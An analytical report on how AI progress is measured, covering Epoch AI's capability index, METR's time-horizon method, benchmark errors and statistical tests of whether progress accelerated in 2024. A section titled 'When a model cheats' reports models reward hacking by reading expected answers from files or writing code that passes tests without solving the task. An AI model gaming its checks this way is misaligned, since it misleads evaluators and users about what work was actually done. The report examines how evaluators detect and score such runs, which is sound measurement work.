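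The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each point of ability adds a fixed amount to it on any one benchmark. That amount differs between benchmarks, and ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML but by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. People who ask how capable a model is may not mean its odds of answering benchmark questions correctly.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay whose author was a contractor for the research group Forethought, raises an objection to nearly every claim about the speed of AI progress. A claim that progress has sped up needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of capability. Benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from the curve the statistician chose. The formula for a logistic curve makes a rise in score from 50% to 73%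 count the same as one from 73% to 88% on every benchmark.

Suppose, for example, that the best model's score rises by 10 points every year, and someone rescales the scores by squaring each one and dividing by 100.

| Year | Original score | Yearly gain | Relabelled score | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 121 | 21 |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 144 | 23 |
| 4 | 130 | 10 | 169 | 25 |
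| 5 | 140 | 10 | 196 | 27 |

Squaring a set of positive capability scores keeps every model's rank, and the predicted benchmark scores stay the same if the formula is rewritten to match. But squaring turns steady progress into acceleration, and taking square roots would turn it into a slowdown. Changing the anchors can't do this, because that only stretches or shifts the scale evenly, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Epoch AI is right that comparisons of slope still hold after a change of anchors, but they may not hold after a nonlinear change such as squaring.

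Researchers already use two scales that are roughly bent versions of each other. Ho and colleagues found that their ability score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon well (*R*² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Their formula is

time horizon = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI is an exponential curve in hours. Estimating the horizon from ECI scores gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 180 minutes for GPT-5, not far from METR's revised figures of 3.5 and 214 minutes.

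The choice of scale can greatly change how large a single release looks. The essay gives METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks apart, as 293 and 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that one update added more than all previous AI progress. The increase was 1.3 doublings in the horizon and 5 points on the ECI. The author finds the comparison in minutes absurd and takes it as a reason not to treat minutes as units of capability.

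He similarly explains the mismatch between the ECI and people's memories of GPT-4 by saying that equal gains in points may not feel equally impressive. If so, the size of each GPT step in ECI points is a poor guide to which one mattered most to users.

The essay's author acknowledges some of the objection's limits. Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right. But he thinks the choice would mostly affect small gaps, such as the one between o3 and o3-pro, and leave the overall picture much the same.

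### Whether two measures of the 2024 speed-up are independent

The more serious worry is about the benchmarks themselves. The ECI and the time horizon both appear to have started rising faster in 2024, but according to the essay, both may have picked up the same distortion. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it would normally be.

Around the time the first reasoning models appeared, benchmark designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers train those models for. Adding these tests makes the combined score depend more on what the new models do best. One researcher found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. If the fit does not fully correct for this change, the same real improvement will look larger on the newer tests.

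METR's task collection also combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks. The trend steepens at about the point where models finish the short actions and start on the long tasks. Long tasks may separate models more sharply because they require many steps in a row. If a task has ten steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 35% of the time. A model with 95% reliability per step will complete it about 60% of the time, so a five-point difference per step becomes a 25-point difference on the whole task.

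According to the essay, this evidence is far from conclusive. The newer tests may really have steeper slopes, and the index may handle them correctly, since its formula includes slopes for that purpose. The older tests' slopes may also look shallow only because most of the models in the data are too good for those tests.

One reply is to check whether the speed-up appears on other scales. According to the essay, Epoch AI tried three and found it on a set of mathematics benchmarks and on METR's time horizon, but not on WeirdML. The mathematics set is part of the ECI, and the time horizon may favour reasoning as the ECI does, so those two results are weaker evidence than they seem. WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, which makes a change harder to see. A stronger check would use the same benchmarks for old and new models throughout. The essay doesn't include this check, because reducing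 an already small dataset could hide a real speed-up.

It also matters whether the change was gradual or sudden. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, as squaring did above, but it can't create a sharp corner. If progress jumps from 6 to 12 points a year when the best model is at 130, the squared scale shows a jump from 15.6 to 31.2, which is still a doubling. An abrupt break therefore can't come from a smooth but badly chosen scale, but it could come from a sudden change in the tests. This is why the argument about benchmark choice is the stronger of the essay's two objections to the 2024 speed-up.

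Another reply is to use units that mean something outside the test. Hours of skilled human work are one candidate, though the Opus example shows that they don't determine how much more capable a model is. The essay favors money. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how capable it is. But spending also depends on competition, subsidies and how quickly firms adopt new tools, so its growth can speed up when model progress hasn't.

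### Which benchmarks count, and how good they are

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. But Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and say that benchmarks in general cover only part of economically useful work. For example, the index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a model that improved enormously only at breaking into computers would barely move it. To compare models on cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to a separate version of the index, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

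A single number also hides differences between models. It predicts results on the best-covered benchmarks fairly well, with an average *R*² of 0.81 on those with more than 40 scores. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on coding and fall short on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to beat their predicted scores on GeoBench. Epoch AI's separate mathematics and software scores show such differences. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These scores can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software, because the method scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the main index.

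Small decisions about the data can also affect the score. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent rebuild of the index, notes that Epoch AI uses each model's best score on every benchmark, while the rebuild treats each thinking setting as a separate model. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results, which Epoch AI tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It has no similar way to correct for developers training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the frontier.

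SWE-bench Verified shows that even a respected benchmark can have serious flaws. Models must fix real problems in open-source software, and hidden tests check their fixes. OpenAI released this human-checked version in August 2024, but in February 2026 it published an audit concluding that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the full set, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

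At least 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified, about 16% of the set, have faulty tests, so a model that writes correct code but doesn't know what those tests expect might get stuck around 84%. However, a model that remembers the published solutions can score higher without being a better programmer. Among top models, a gain of a few points could therefore reflect better memory more than better coding. An earlier result also suggested a problem with the benchmark. When Ho and colleagues used its scores alone to predict METR's time horizons, their predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

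A wrong ceiling can also distort the ability estimate. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 80% puts a model about 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty if the ceiling is 100%. If the true ceiling is 84%, the model has reached 95% of the achievable score, which puts it about 30 points above. The other benchmarks in the index reduce the effect of such an error, but they can't cancel it if several have the same fault.

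FrontierMath also had errors. A corrected edition, released in June 2026 with Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The 5% score at launch was on the original 50 problems and GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% was on the corrected set, so some of the rise may come from the corrections.

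## Measuring progress by the length of task a model can finish

A time horizon expresses what a model can do in hours of skilled human work, which is probably why METR's chart became the best-known picture of AI progress. But it is easy to read too much into the number, because turning a set of tasks into a figure in hours requires several choices, some of which change the trend.

### From human times to a horizon

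METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must be self-contained, with a result that a program can score. METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average.

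The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

The model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and use tools, and adjusts this set-up on a small, separate group of tasks. METR then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens to finish.

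METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the ECI's, but METR measures difficulty as the logarithm of the time a task takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' scores.

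Two points determine the whole curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so *β* is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565. Each doubling of the human time multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by e^(−0.565), or about 0.57. The other rows in this table follow from the formula.

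| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in success rate makes a large change in the horizon. If GPT-5 had succeeded on 55% of the 137-minute tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would have been about 175 minutes, or 28% longer.

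A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A developer cannot lengthen the horizon by stringing short tasks together. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up.

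### Reliability and the 80% horizon

The most common complaint about the chart is that succeeding half the time isn't much of an achievement. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a 50% threshold does not address it. The GPT-5 curve supports him to the extent that the horizon shrinks sharply at higher success rates. The 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, and extrapolating the curve to 99% gives about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

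A model with a 50% success rate may still complete some tasks every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency helps users only if they can tell in advance which tasks the model will complete.

The threshold matters much less for the pace of progress. GPT-5 raised the best 50% horizon from 110 to 137 minutes and the best 80% horizon from 20 to 25 minutes, each a gain of about a quarter. METR also finds very similar trends at the two levels over longer periods. If the 50% horizon stays about 5.5 times the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, and both double every four months, the 80% horizon is about ten months behind. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude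 Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had in early 2026, while METR's 50% figure was around 16 hours.

### The doubling time since March 2025

METR introduced the method in March 2025 and reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with revised tasks and new software for running them. METR gives trends from several starting dates for both versions. The yearly growth in the last column is calculated from the doubling times.

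| Version | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Original tasks | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Original tasks | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019, older models on original tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
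| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The same measurements can support a slow trend or a fast one, depending on the starting date. The online post *metr time horizons now 10x year* gives a middle estimate of about 10 times growth a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. Later starting dates give shorter doubling times, which suggests that progress sped up, but they also leave fewer models to fit a line through.

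In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitting procedure from choosing extreme values when there is little data to constrain them. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. The mistake probably affected the newest models most because they failed so few tasks, which gave the penalty more influence over the fitted curve. The overall trend barely changed. Metavert gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, compared with 131 days in January.

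### Why new tasks alone changed the trend

The January revision changed the trend more than the March correction did, although no model had changed. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% and a later GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for the older models and a higher one for GPT-5 made the trend line steeper, reducing the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

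For example, suppose an older model solves 5 of 10 tasks that take people 5 minutes, and a newer one solves 5 of 10 tasks that take people 2 hours. Their horizons are 5 minutes and 2 hours, a factor of 24. The testers then add five tasks at each length. The older model solves one of the new short tasks and the newer model solves four of the new long ones, so their success rates become 40% and 60%. On a curve as shallow as GPT-5's, the older model's horizon drops to about 3 minutes and the newer model's rises to about 3.3 hours, a factor of 65. If the models are 29 months apart, the doubling time falls from 6.3 months to 4.8.

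METR thinks that something like this happened and that its new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new software seems to have mattered little. On the revised tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new.

METR considers the revised set an improvement, but it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so a model's horizon depends on which tasks are used to measure it. The doubling time is 165 days in the original version and 131 days in the revision because the tasks changed, so the difference is not evidence that progress sped up.

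### Running out of long tasks

To estimate how long a task a model can finish, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, which helped for a while. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

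Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, about double the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. However, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and that METR's staff called the measurement extremely noisy. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

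The upper limit disappears because only a few results on long tasks can separate models with very different horizons. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve 44% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 60-hour horizon should solve 75%. With ten such tasks, that is a difference of only about three successes, which chance or a couple of faulty tasks could easily produce. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

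METR replaced the suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluation, which covers public models and also uses a second index, the MCI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer to finish, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and that models did worse on the open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on the main chart GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

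These numbers fit the earlier ones fairly well. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 3.5 doublings above the 214 minutes that METR estimated for GPT-5 in January. The models came out nearly 13 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. This is only a rough check, because the tasks have changed.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as the 109 days estimated from METR's original tasks for models since 2024, and slower than the 89 days from Time Horizon 1.1. The update therefore supports a continuing fast trend but gives no sign of further acceleration in 2026. Faisal doesn't say which models the 3.6-month figure covers, and the January results show how much the estimate can depend on that choice.

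### Errors in the human times

Timing people on tasks is expensive, and this becomes a problem again as tasks get longer. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The rest were estimates, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too.

The measured times also have weaknesses. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing familiar work, because the people it hires start with no knowledge of the project, much as a new employee or freelancer would. METR also averages only successful attempts, which leaves out the people who gave up or got the task wrong and who might have needed much longer.

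ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these uncertainties matter by carrying them through the whole calculation. Taking failed human attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

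An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so on a logarithmic axis the whole line moves up or down but keeps its slope. Witkin's criticism of the sample is therefore a good reason to doubt that a given model can do 12 hours of work, but a weaker reason to doubt how fast horizons are growing.

An error in the recorded human times matters more if it grows with the length of the task. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 4.9 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the recorded times were right for short tasks, but tasks near GPT-5's horizon took people twice as long as recorded, the doubling time would be 4.2 months. If those longer tasks took half as long as recorded, it would be 5.9 months.

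ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible error of this kind that the available data can't test. They would finish those tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones would have, so the hard tasks would look too short and progress too slow. METR does say that its contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Estimated times could be wrong in either direction, so the November doubling time is less secure than a trend based on measured times.

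Even with perfect human times, METR's method would still assume that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily for most task lengths but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore already close to doing 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, even though both are tenfold increases.

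The best models crossed that flat stretch during the period when the trend appears to have steepened. On the revised tasks, METR put GPT-4o at 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, at 57 minutes, a doubling every 82 days. Some of that speed probably came from the flat stretch rather than from unusually fast progress.

It can't be the whole explanation, because the pace hardly dropped once models had passed 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 97 days. But that doubling time depends heavily on Opus 4.6's uncertain score. If its horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be about 150 days.

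### When a model cheats

A program scores METR's tasks, and a model can sometimes pass one without doing the work. It might find the expected answer in a file, or write code that satisfies the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it automatically and by hand, and several reviewers examine the flagged runs before METR settles the score. Models could easily exploit some of the tasks that METR changed or removed in January 2026.

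METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, so the scoring rule alone shifted the estimate by more than 16 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November.

The shallow curve is partly responsible. With GPT-5's slope, a horizon of 11 hours corresponds to a 42% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours to 91%. A model that cheated on about half of its longest tasks could therefore have either horizon. METR also had too few long tasks for a figure like 270 hours to mean much.

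Every way of scoring such runs has a flaw. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes rewards fooling the scorer, which is a skill but doesn't get the work done. Leaving them out overstates the model's ability if it cheats most on the tasks it can't do. Counting them as failures is probably best for judging useful work, since an employer who received the result would have to do the task again.

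To measure the trend, METR has to apply the same rule on cheating to every model. If newer models cheat more often, a strict rule will make progress look slower than a lenient one does, and changing the rule partway through would bend the trend line. Nor do the 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and the working week for GPT-6 Astra show that the later model was worse, because the figures are comparable only if both the tasks and the scoring match.

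### Evidence from outside METR's task suite

METR's results depend heavily on its choices, so it helps to compare them with other series. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own set of cybersecurity tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's results as of May 2026, which put the newest models above the trend since 2024. These results are useful because the ECI hardly covers cybersecurity. But cybersecurity is also one of the main subjects in METR's suite, and hacking tasks usually have a result that a computer can check, so agreement between the two series may be only weak evidence about other kinds of work.

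*EdgeBench*, from the Chinese company ByteDance (ByteDance Seed, 2026), instead tracks how models' scores improve while they work on a task. Models had at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks, which include scientific problems, large software projects, formal proofs, games and professional work in finance, law and healthcare. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average. A model can test its work locally without limit and can also submit it to a separate judge, which returns a score or comments based on hidden criteria.

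Scores start low, rise and level off. Averaged over all the tasks, they closely follow the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time the model has been working, *S*_max is the score it would eventually reach, *t*_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *β* is how sharply the curve rises. Suppose *S*_max is 60, *t*_mid is 2 hours and *β* is 1. The model scores 30 after 2 hours and about 51 after 12. If a successor's *t*_mid is 1 hour, it reaches 30 in half the time and 40 after 2 hours.

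*EdgeBench* finds that learning speed roughly doubled every three months among leading models released since September 2025. It rose about eightfold over 221 days, which taken alone would mean doubling every 74 days. Both rates are at least as fast as METR's doubling every 3.6 months, and they are based on a wider range of work and do not depend on how long people take to do it.

This trend calls for caution, however, because it covers less than a year and the main experiment has only five models. The curve's close fit, with an *R*² of 0.998, measures how predictably scores rise within a run, not how steadily each model improves on the last. Because *t* is elapsed time, a model that produces text faster could appear to learn faster even if it needs just as many attempts. Every task also has a judge that can score the result, as in METR's original suite, but work outside a test often has none.

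METR has itself tried a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person only below that budget. METR first tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

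Six models tried to improve on an already highly optimised entry, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, found gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The test measures the amount of improvement rather than pass or fail, so it doesn't become too easy as METR's task suite did. However, a single contest isn't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain.

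## Testing whether a trend has sped up

METR's shorter doubling times for later starting dates could reflect a real speed-up or random scatter in a short series. A statistical test compares how well a constant rate and a changing rate fit the same scores. The changing rate always fits at least as well because it is more flexible, so the test checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than the extra flexibility alone would explain.

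### A line with a bend

The simplest description of a change in rate is a hinge, a line that bends once:

score = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *t* is time and *τ* is the date of the bend. The score rises by *b* points a year before *τ*, when the last term is zero, and by *b* + *c* points a year after it. The two parts meet at *τ*, so the line doesn't jump. If *c* is zero, the hinge is a straight line.

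For a given *τ*, ordinary least squares finds the *a*, *b* and *c* that minimize the sum of squared errors. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for *τ*, leaving out the two ends of the period, and kept the date with the smallest sum. It used the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and November 2025. The best date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after, an increase of 85%. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gives a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

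### Paying for extra parameters

Two standard scores, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), penalise a model for each parameter it uses. For fits like these, they are

AIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

where *n* is the number of data points, *k* the number of parameters and RSS the sum of squared errors. Lower is better for both. With 17 points, an extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and 2.8 to the BIC. The AIC is meant to pick the model that would predict new data best, and the BIC to pick the one that is most probable given the data.

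Epoch AI compared the hinge only with a straight line. The table adds three other descriptions of the trend, calculated with the same formulas from Epoch AI's published scores. Two of them put the change on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

| Description of the 17 records | Parameters | Sum of squared errors | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
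| Smooth curve (quadratic) | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| One-off jump on 12 September 2024, same slope throughout | 3 | 161 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| Hinge on 12 September 2024 | 3 | 159 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Hinge at the best date, 8 April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The hinge at the best date has 42% less squared error than the straight line, which is enough to outweigh the AIC and BIC penalties for its two extra parameters. Epoch AI converts the differences in score into an evidence ratio of 13.5 from the AIC and a Bayes factor of 5.7 from the BIC. This is decent evidence of a speed-up, though far from proof. With a Bayes factor of 5.7, someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the hinge a probability of about 85%, and someone who started at 3 to 1 against it should end up at roughly 2 to 1 in favour.

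The evidence is much weaker on what kind of speed-up it was. The last three rows are within a point of each other on both scores, so in December 2025 the records weren't enough to tell a lasting rise in the rate from a single jump. The smooth curve does a little worse, but not by enough to rule out gradual acceleration. Epoch AI noted that it had not tested a smooth alternative.

### How precise the estimate is

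To find out how much its result depended on particular models, Epoch AI drew 17 records at random from the original 17, allowing repeats, and compared the hinge with the straight line again. It did this 2,000 times. The hinge had a lower AIC in 90% of these samples and a lower BIC in about 80%. For the size and date of the break, Epoch AI resampled the dataset, found the new record-setters each time and refitted the hinge to them. The middle 90% of those estimates gives these intervals:

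| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one lies wholly above 1, which supports the claim that the rate rose, but the rate could have risen by as little as a third or as much as tripled. The break could have come at almost any time from just after GPT-4's release to the summer of 2024. These intervals also assume exactly one break between two straight lines. A hinge fit always returns a break date, even if the data curve gently and have no sharp break.

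The earlier rate is less reliable than the later one. Only six of the 17 records came before April 2024, and four of those came within 14 weeks in the winter of 2021–22. In that time the record rose from 104.0, for DeepMind's Gopher, to 118.6, for GPT-3.5. The fitted line is about 6 points too high for Gopher and about 6 points too low for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI advises caution with individual scores from before 2023, though it says that leaving those models out does not substantially change its conclusions.

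### Judging curves by their forecasts

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared more curves and judged them by how well they forecast. It covered four measures, each with data from about 2022 or later:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML

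It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the score and *t* the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | constant rate |
| Reasoning split | a separate line for each type of model | a jump, a new rate, or both |
| Piecewise line | a line with at most one break | one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | very gradual acceleration |
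| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | acceleration set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*·e^(*ct*) | the rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | infinite at date *t*₀ |

Because the time horizon is already a logarithm here, the exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

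Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's forecasts were from the scores over the next six months. It then added one observation at a time to the fitting data, refitting and forecasting again until it reached the end of the series. A curve that fits random scatter tends to forecast badly, so this method needs no separate penalty for extra parameters.

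Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. To check the ranking, it left out single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and looked at whether a different curve came first.

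The split also benefited from hindsight, which cross-validation doesn't remove. In 2026, Epoch AI chose to fit a separate line to reasoning models, when everyone knew how important they had become. Someone forecasting in June 2024 would not have known that these models were coming or that they would need their own line.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers' recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go unnoticed.

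The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. The results fit that warning only loosely, because WeirdML, where progress did not speed up, is also scored by a program.

### A single jump or a lasting change

A new technique can raise scores once without making later progress faster. Suppose the best score rises 6 points a year, and a new training method adds a one-time gain of 5 points. The score rises 11 points that year, so the rate seems to have nearly doubled, but the next year's gain is 6 again. If the method also raises the yearly rate to 14, the gap between new models and the old trend keeps growing.

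A one-time jump and a lasting rise in the rate of improvement lead to very different forecasts. If scores jump 5 points once and then keep rising at the old rate of 6 points a year, every later milestone arrives ten months earlier. If the rate rises to 14 points a year and stays there, a milestone 42 points away takes three years instead of seven.

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis shows signs of both. Its line for reasoning models starts on 12 September 2024 at 137.3, which is 4.7 points above its line for non-reasoning models on that date. By the end of February 2025, when the non-reasoning line stops, the gap had grown to 8.3 points.

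A jump also helps to explain why the hinge puts the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The hinge's two lines have to meet, so it can only fit a sudden jump in scores by getting steeper before the jump happens. The line for reasoning models, if extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was on sale. Reasoning models could therefore still have caused much of the change, even though the hinge puts the break before their release.

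The releases of 2026 provide a better test of whether the higher rate lasted. The descriptions fitted to the 17 records up to November 2025 imply these scores for 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra:

| Description fitted to data up to November 2025 | Implied record on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| One-off jump, same slope throughout | 158.1 |
| Straight line | 159.5 |
| Hinge on 8 April 2024 | 166.5 |
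| Smooth curve (quadratic) | 167.6 |
| Hinge on 12 September 2024 | 167.9 |
| **GPT-6 Astra's actual score** | **167** |

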